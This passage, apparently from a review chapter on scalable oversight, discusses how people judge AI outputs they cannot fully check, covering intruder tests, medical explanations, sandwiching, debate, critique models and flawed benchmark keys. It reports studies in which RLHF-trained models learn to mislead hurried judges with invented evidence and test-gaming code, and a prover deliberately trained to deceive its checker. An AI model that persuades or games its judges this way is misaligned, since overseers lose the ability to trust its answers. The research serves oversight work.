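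The opposite happened with one topic, which consisted mostly of abbreviations from company results, such as "6mo", "otc", "rev" and "qtr". Workers rated it only 1.6, but 77% found the intruder, presumably because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations. So an uninformed evaluator can make a topic look worse in a rating task than in an intruder test.

### Philosophy students and philosophical topics

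In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) chose evaluators who knew the field. They trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, with about 10, 25 and 50 topics each. Ten undergraduate philosophy students with relevant training gave nearly 4,000 answers. Five took an intruder test with 330 questions, and the other five took a new test with 467 questions.

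As in the test by Faruqui and colleagues, the intruder ranked low in the tested topic and high in another. It also had to be about as frequent in the articles as the topic's top words. Students found the intruder 90% of the time for BERTopic and 69% of the time for Top2Vec, both of which are based on text embeddings. Automated coherence scores ranked the models in nearly the reverse order, with Top2Vec first and BERTopic second to last.

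Even under these conditions, the questions were not equally hard across models. Prouteau and colleagues later measured how similar each intruder was in meaning to the topic's words and found that the intruders were closer for some models than for others. Closer intruders were harder to find, though the correlation was weak (−0.145), and adjusting for similarity did not change the ranking of the models.

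In a specialist field, how close an intruder seems to a topic also depends on what the evaluator knows. Suppose the topic is "probability", "bayesian", "evidence" and "belief", and the intruder is "entropy". A layperson might pick "entropy" as the intruder because it sounds like physics, while a student who knows that entropy also measures uncertainty in a probability distribution might hesitate. Knowledge can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, so an experimenter should have a specialist check the intruders before the test.

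The new test, Topic Word Mixing, measures whether people can tell a model's topics apart. An intruder test cannot measure this, because five topics could each be good and still all be about probability. Half of the questions list the top eight words of one topic, and the other half list the top four words from each of two topics. A mixed question might combine "probability", "bayesian", "evidence" and "belief" with "cause", "effect", "intervention" and "mechanism". The student answers "1" or "2", depending on how many topics she sees.

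Prouteau and colleagues mixed topics that were close in meaning, since almost anyone can separate distant ones such as probability and genetics. They also printed four of the eight words in bold. In mixed questions, the bold words all came from one topic, and in the others they were chosen at random. Students therefore only had to decide whether the bold and plain words differed in subject, not how to divide the words.

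The test's automated counterpart is topic diversity:

diversity = number of different words among all the topics' top words ÷ (number of topics × top words per topic)

Ten topics with ten words each would score 0.90 for diversity if they contained 90 different words. Top2Vec had the highest diversity, 0.98 to 1.00, and also did best with the students, with an F1 score of 0.80. Diversity matched the human results less closely for the other models. The four lowest-scoring kinds of model had similar results with people, although their diversity scores differed.

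The students agreed much less in the mixing test than in the intruder test, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.27 compared with 0.69. Low agreement is understandable when the topics are similar, but with five students per test it leaves large margins of error. The mixing score also depends on coherence, because a student who sees no theme in a single topic may answer "2".

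Prouteau and colleagues suggest that automated coherence may be less reliable in specialist fields. Their experiment had no general texts for comparison, so it cannot show this on its own. Hoyle and colleagues also found similar mismatches with Wikipedia and a newspaper. Prouteau and colleagues had no lay evaluators either, so their experiment does not show how much the students' training helped. Giving the same questions to students of another subject would test this.

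### Answers that non-experts cannot check

Evaluators usually notice when they don't know a topic's vocabulary. They are less likely to notice when they don't understand the subject of an answer or explanation, because it may be written in ordinary words.

GPQA is a 2023 test of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access.

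Random guessing would score 25%. If the non-experts either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew only 12% of the answers, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. Non-experts who know so little have little basis for judging whether a model's answer is correct. They might still follow a good explanation, because checking can be easier than answering, but GPQA did not test that. The specialists also deliberately wrote questions that were hard to look up, so the gap would be smaller for most everyday questions.

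Models have since surpassed these scores. Most reports use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 96.0%, with five other recent models between 92.6% and 95.3%.

Artificial Analysis prints human scores of 65% and 34% next to these figures, but the human scores are for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that two experts had both answered correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. Selecting questions this way raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts', so 96% and 65% are not results on the same test. The models' lead over non-experts is still far too large for the selection to explain.

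### Laypeople and experts judging the same explanations

In medical studies, laypeople have judged explanations that specialists also assessed. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from a website where doctors reply and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the team classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

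In the first experiment, 98 members of the public rated how well they understood a selection of the answers, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.56 for the model's low-accuracy answers, 4.53 for its high-accuracy answers and 4.32 for the doctors' answers. A wrong answer can be clear, so these ratings are not mistakes. But people also found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

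Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer fell into this group if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". Even so, Shekar and colleagues found that lay approval did not reveal the doubts that four physicians would have raised.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. Evaluators at three levels of experience chose the better answer to each question and noted whether either answer contained factual errors.

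| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in ChatGPT's answer | Found errors in the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

Evaluators at all three levels agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.94), but much less on which answers contained errors (0.49). A beginner may be able to choose between two answers when one is clearly better, but may be unreliable at confirming that an answer has no errors. The expert reported the most errors, but the beginner reported more than the advanced evaluator. There was only one verdict per answer at each level, so these differences may reflect individual strictness as much as knowledge.

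In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect people's own decisions. They asked 623 laypeople whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right on ten of them. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

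| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Also highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Also similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Also a written explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, written explanations gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare answer. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would beat the bare answer only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

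The details in the explanations were mostly accurate. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a layperson has no way of knowing how much is normal. Three dermatologists also graded the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople trusted written explanations more than the other kinds, especially among explanations the dermatologists had graded poorly.

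In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named skin conditions from photographs. Xu and colleagues describe them as resistant to the AI's errors, and the AI's answer helped them most when it came without an explanation. But the physicians had a much harder task, because they had to type in a diagnosis instead of choosing between two. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, so they had far less accuracy to lose than the laypeople, who started at 70%. The researchers warn against comparing the two experiments directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of the study, says the effect of the explanations shrank sharply with clinical training but did not disappear.

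### Finding informed evaluators, or informing them

A few specialists do not provide a reliable standard, although recruiting them is the most obvious remedy. The three dermatologists in Xu and colleagues' study agreed with a kappa of only 0.42 on whether an explanation was correct and 0.37 on whether it was informative. Specialists can also rate a label too highly because they fill in what it leaves out. If all the examples involve zinc, a biochemist may read "metal binding" as zinc binding and approve a label that would mislead anyone who hasn't seen the examples.

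A glossary costs less and lets laypeople take the test, but it may give away the answer. If the definitions of "basidia" and "hyphae" both mention fungi and the intruder's does not, a participant only has to look for the word "fungus". It is better to give the glossary to a random half of the participants and to include some jumbled topics. If the glossary raises scores for the real topics but not for the jumbled ones, the vocabulary was the obstacle. Random assignment also prevents people from sorting themselves into familiar and unfamiliar groups.

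Asking evaluators how familiar they are with the subject is even cheaper, but a short vocabulary quiz would be more reliable than their own reports. Either can help with unfamiliar terms, but neither would have shown that workers did not recognise a property listing.

An option to answer "cannot judge" prevents some guesses from counting as verdicts, as long as the experimenter reports how many people choose it. If 16 of 20 people cannot judge a label and the other four approve it, "100% approval" would be a misleading summary. The option also relies on people recognizing when they don't know enough to judge. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants also guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, but their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Such people would seldom choose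 "cannot judge" for a fluent answer. Other methods, such as having two models debate in front of the judge, are meant to supply the missing knowledge during the test.

Selecting informed evaluators also changes the question from whether people can understand an output to whether experts can. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded people who did not know the words, D-VAE's topics looked better, but a general reader would still have trouble with them. A researcher who searched long enough might find a specialist for almost any label and call the whole model interpretable, although no single person could understand more than a small part of it.

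Hoyle and colleagues reply that topic models have no generic reader. People who use them to analyse texts normally know the field, so a test should use the readers for whom the topics are meant. This is a good reason to let mycologists judge a topic model of mycology papers, but it does not settle who should judge a model of newspaper articles, which have many kinds of reader. For newspaper articles, the experimenter can usefully report the share of people who know the words, along with the score among those who do.

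Evaluating medical advice for patients requires both patients and physicians. Patients can show whether they understand an explanation, for example by saying what they would do next. Physicians can judge whether the explanation is right and whether that next step would be safe.

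## Judging answers from a model that knows more than the judge

Sometimes nobody available knows as much about a question as the model does, so the judge has to decide mainly from the model's own explanation. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Experimenters study it by deliberately creating a knowledge gap. They choose questions they have reference answers for, make sure the judge can't easily find those answers alone, and have a model argue for an answer that may be wrong.

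The gap in knowledge between model and judge can come from specialist questions, such as those in GPQA, or from a text that the judge isn't allowed to read or doesn't have time to read. The right passage is all that a judge who hasn't read the text needs, but a judge without specialist training may not understand the passage even after reading it.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising on models that already outperform most people at a particular task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into an experimental plan. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results at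 the end.

In an example from Cotra, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from GPT-3, and clinicians then check it. GPT-3 was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all experts, except that here experts can still check the results.

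Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants could chat with an Anthropic model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from school subjects to professional knowledge. Another group had five minutes to answer each question from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Each group answered 100 questions with the model and 100 different questions without it.

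| Share of right answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but the results come from only four people per task. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group, who scored 84% or 89% without help, because the design requires participants who don't already know the material. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which someone judging a truly superior model would not.

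Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simple explanation for the MMLU result: people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A rough calculation supports this. If a person either knows the answer or guesses among four options, a score of 57% means that she knows about 43% of the answers. If the model is right on 57% of the others, copying it there gives

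0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755

which is almost exactly the observed 75.4%. The model may be less accurate on questions that people find hard, so copying need not account for the whole gain. But it could produce most of it without anyone having judged an explanation, and the gain would shrink as models came to know everything that people know.

The same calculation gives only 72% for QuALITY, where people reached 77%. They had the story and could ask the model for a quotation, then search the text for it. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help works when it makes an answer easy to check.

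### Training a model to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to write outputs that the second one scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that are well argued, the second model learns to score such answers highly, and the first model learns to write them.

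In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people through ordinary training. They had 35 experienced readers judge answers to QuALITY questions. Each reader saw the story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

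For the story questions, the researchers trained one model on ratings of arguments about such questions and another on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The table shows how people's judgements changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Stories, specific ratings | Stories, general preferences | Programs |
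|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specific ratings, readers were wrong on 58.5% of the story questions, more often than if they had tossed a coin.

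Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. Some switched from defending answer A to defending answer B, and some used invented evidence that made no sense. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

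Several checks make other explanations unlikely. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task, made more errors after the model's training, so the result did not come from a few easily misled people. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they probably did not make more errors by rushing. When Wen and colleagues used the same training method but rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

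Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train the programming model on directly, so they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They had noticed that people mostly write a few simple tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but it only approximates human approval. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old.

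The larger limit is that the readers were at a disadvantage only because they were short of time. They could understand the stories and had them at hand, but couldn't read them in three minutes. With an hour, they would presumably have caught most of the errors. The experiment shows how hurried judges perform, which is relevant because many ratings used in training come from people in a hurry. It does not show how a specialist with enough time would have done.

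### Being persuaded and judging correctly

An explanation can persuade people to accept an answer whether or not the answer is right. As in the earlier example of loan applications, people can accept more right answers and more wrong ones without becoming more accurate overall. If half of the answers are right, accuracy improves only when the acceptance rate for right answers rises by more than the rate for wrong ones.

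*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when these experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

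These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. The likely cause of the advantage matters here because a judge who receives ten claims in the time it takes to check one has to take the other nine on trust. Steyvers and colleagues had found with older models that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

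### Critiques and checkable solutions

One way to help the judge is to give her a list of possible faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) trained a model to write critiques of answers and showed the critiques to people looking for flaws in those answers. With this help, people found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, and they rated the answers lower. The largest increase was in minor flaws.

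People who had merely become stricter would also report more flaws and give lower ratings, so more criticism does not necessarily mean better judgement. The raters changed only 15% of the model's critiques they used. This could mean the critiques were good, or that people adopted them as readily as Schroeder's participants adopted GPT-4's labels. Counting how often people rejected correct answers, with and without critiques, would help distinguish these explanations.

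McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a reviewer who believes such a report may reject code that works. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

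A reviewer can fairly easily confirm a critique of code by running the program and seeing whether it fails. A critique of a legal argument can't be tested this way, and a non-lawyer may be no better at judging the critique than at judging the argument itself.

Developers can also train the model to write solutions that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that training only for right answers in grade-school mathematics can make the solutions harder to follow. Its remedy is a game in which a small model checks the solutions. The game trains one version of the solver, the honest one, to write correct solutions that the checker accepts, and a deceptive version to write wrong solutions that the checker accepts. The checker learns from both. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the honest solver's solutions more accurately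 but the deceptive solver's less accurately.

That second result resembles what Wen and colleagues found, although here the researchers deliberately trained the solver to deceive. The method also needs known answers for training, and its developers aim to reduce or remove that need in later work. Most adults can solve grade-school problems if they have time, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who lack the skill.

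### Two debaters or one adviser

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows less than either debater. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for a randomly assigned answer, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

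Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters to imitate models more skilled than those of the time. Most were members of New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science fiction story from QuALITY that the judge could not. Each turn allowed up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software marked as genuine.

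After each round, the judge could stop or ask for more. Her score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. At *p* = 0.80, one more round would have to raise *p* to about 0.83 to pay for itself. The penalty kept judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story.

Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with one adviser, and the debates were a third shorter than the sessions with an adviser. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which better advisers should do more often. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced the single adviser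 partway through data collection. With GPT-4 as debater and adviser, they found no difference between the two methods.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models did help human judges, using the same kind of hidden story and genuine quotations. The debaters wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Debate may have helped here, and not with GPT-4 in the earlier study, because the arguments were stronger, but the judges and procedures also differed.

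Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, this time with language models as judges. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. When a single adviser argued alone, more persuasive models made verdicts less accurate, because advisers with the wrong answer benefited more. Whether persuasiveness makes a judge less accurate may therefore depend on whether an equally persuasive opponent is arguing back.

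### What hidden texts leave out

The story experiments favour debate in several ways. The story contains the answer, and Khan and colleagues used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. The judge can trust the quotations and understand them at once. For example, if the question is why a captain turned his ship around and one debater quotes a line about an empty fuel tank, the judge then knows nearly as much about the matter as the debaters do.

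Quotations do not close a gap in skill. If two models disagree about what a chemical reaction produces, each may cite a genuine rule from a textbook. The judge has to know which rule applies, and she cannot learn that from quotations unless she can follow the chemistry. She may even side with the wrong model because the rule it cites is simpler. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way a model can be stronger than its judge.

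Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five conditions, 507 online participants chose a statement before and after. The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

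Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a significant gain (*p* = .028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging, but that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. The study shows that people switched to the right answer more often than away from it, but not that they ended up clearly better than chance, because the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%.

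People who felt sure after a debate were right more often. When the researchers kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%, but this left just 28% of the judgements. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65% accuracy. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

The gap between 58% here and 88% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues fits the view that hiding the text from judges makes debate look more effective than it is. It does not prove this, because the studies differ in other ways. Khan's judges were trained and selected, the debates were longer, and software verified the quotations. Carro's participants each read one short debate. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. A cleaner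 test would give the same judges the same questions with and without verified quotations.

Language models were poor substitutes for people in this experiment. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's verdicts (from 85% to 90%) when the researchers did not instruct it to hold a particular belief, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used AI judges, which decided whether a stronger model's answer deserved a reward. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither result shows what human judges would do on the same tasks.

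### Advisers who are usually right

A real model gives its own best answer rather than arguing for a randomly chosen one, and people know that its answer is usually right. Recchia and colleagues reproduced this in two experiments by telling participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language, and the model answered 75% of them correctly.

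In the first experiment, 192 online participants answered four questions each, then talked to the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's first answer every time. Before the conversation, half of them had read an argument for each of the two answers. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but participants who had read them did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

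In 72 conversations, people answered correctly although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer. In 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model said, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions works only if the model contradicts itself, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval did so less.

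People had much more time in the second experiment. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of suggested questions to look up, written by the model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

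Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming each one may make the conclusion seem more credible. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per right answer did not prevent this.

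Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, and the best two (90% and 88%) beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. With only ten people, this could be luck. It could also mean that seeing the model's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the model's, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

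What counts as a good result also depends on how often the adviser is right. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones would score 78% with an adviser who is right half the time, the same as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study.

| Adviser is right on | Accuracy if she accepts everything | Accuracy if she judges each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of questions | 50% | 78% |
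| 75% of questions | 75% | 84% |
| 95% of questions | 95% | 89% |

The judge is equally good at judging answers in all three rows, but with the most accurate adviser she would score higher by accepting every answer. She rejects two thirds of the wrong answers, but there are so few of them that she rejects more right answers than wrong ones. Her judging is still worthwhile if accepting one wrong answer does more harm than rejecting several right ones. Researchers who run an experiment with a capable model therefore also need to report the score for accepting every answer.

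## When experts cannot tell whether the model is right

Researchers could tell who was misled in the sandwiching and debate experiments because they already had the right answers, which came from experts. As models become more capable than the experts, such answers become harder to trust, and unsolved questions have no reference answers.

### Wrong reference answers

A benchmark usually scores models against a fixed answer key. If the key gives 17 and the right answer is 18, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, but a model that repeats the key writer's mistake gets credit.

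Such errors can be common even in tests written by specialists. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. An error can be in the wording of a question as well as in its answer, so fewer than 42% of the answers may have been wrong. With so many flawed problems, small differences between scores on the old version deserve little trust.

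SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model tries to fix a fault, and a set of tests decides whether it succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. For example, a test might require a function name that the task never mentions. OpenAI had picked tasks that looked suspicious, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty tasks in the audit make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

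The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that reproduces the original programmer's fix from its training data can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. The benchmark may then rank it above a model that worked out a different correct fix.

Auditing the tasks that models fail is sensible, but it misses cases where a model gets credit for a wrong answer. These audits become more productive as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, the model's errors are unrelated to the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. A model that is wrong on 20% of questions will disagree with the key on 24% of them, and the model will be right in only 17% of those disagreements. A model that is wrong on 2% of questions will disagree with the key on 6.9% and be right in 71% of those cases. This calculation is difficult to apply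 because researchers normally use the key to estimate a model's error rate.

Experts can re-examine the disputed questions as long as they can still follow the model's reasoning. When they can't, researchers need another kind of evidence.

### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program knows

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. It plays better than any person, so when a grandmaster disagrees with one of its moves, the grandmaster is probably wrong. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that top players lack and teach those ideas to them.

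They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for directions that separate the two:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity along a continuation it preferred, and *z*⁻ is its activity along one it rejected. They also required most of the numbers in *v* to be zero, so that each concept would involve only a small part of the network.

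This produced far more concepts than anyone could study, so the researchers kept only those that were new and teachable. They counted a concept as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns from human games could. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, then checked whether that version chose the stronger one's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

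Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. Next, they studied those positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations, but without any written explanation. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the new positions than in the first set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

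Each player faced only 12 to 16 positions per stage, and the gains ranged from one extra position solved to five. Even if the players had learned nothing and each was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no control group. Studying AlphaZero's moves may simply make a grandmaster more willing to consider strange ones, whatever the concept. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions before taking the same final test. Since grandmasters are scarce, the study could instead have taught each player half of the concepts and tested them on all of them.

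Even so, the design has an advantage over asking experts whether an explanation makes sense. To do well in the final stage, a grandmaster has to recognise when the idea applies in a position she hasn't seen, not just find AlphaZero's moves convincing. Doing well is therefore good evidence that she has understood at least part of the idea. The score measures her agreement with the model, as in forward simulation, but in chess she can also play the moves in real games and find out whether they work.

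As in other prediction tests, the player may still be unable to state the idea. The experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire, because the teachability filter removed the concepts that the weaker network could not learn.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters had no names for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is a general problem, because models and people divide up the world differently and ordinary words often fit a model's concepts badly. They propose creating new words that people and models can both use, specific enough to tell people something and general enough to be useful in many situations.

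Researchers taught a model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already have both concepts, so the tests show that a model can learn a word from people, but not that people can learn a word for one of the model's own concepts, which is the harder half of the proposal.

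A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, had models define their new words in plain English. To check a definition, the researchers put it into the model's instructions and measured whether it had the intended effect. Some definitions worked even though they contained words that people would consider unrelated to the concept. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. A model can therefore act correctly on a definition that would mislead a human reader.

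A test with people could use the grandmasters' procedure. Participants would see texts the model wrote with and without the new word in its instructions, then sort further texts into the two groups. If they succeeded, they would have learned how the model uses the word, whether or not they could define it.

### Protein features that match no annotation

Biologists meet the same problem when a protein model appears to detect something they have never catalogued. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model trained on amino acid sequences. They compared the latents with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database maintained by experts. In each layer, up to 2,548 latents matched a known concept, such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 neurons.

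Each autoencoder had 10,240 latents, so about three quarters or more had no good match. An unmatched latent might respond to something new, to a mixture of familiar things, or to nothing of biological interest. Comparing latents with the database can't show which. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe latents, and tested the descriptions with a form of simulation scoring. A high score shows that a latent follows a describable pattern, but the pattern may be unimportant to the protein.

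The better-supported cases were annotations missing from Swiss-Prot. One latent was active in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box, and another database, InterPro, supported the presence of one. This is evidence that the latent can find things the annotators missed. But biologists already knew about Nudix boxes, so it does not confirm a new concept.

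When experts cannot tell whether the model is right, somebody would have to make a new observation to find out. A biochemist could alter the amino acids on which an unexplained latent is active and measure whether the protein still works, then do the same with an equal number of amino acids elsewhere in the protein. She should choose both sets and predict the result before the experiment. The sets should contain the same kinds of amino acid, since the Boltz-1 study found that a simple rule based on the kind of amino acid did about as well as Claude.

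### Two proofs ahead of their explanations

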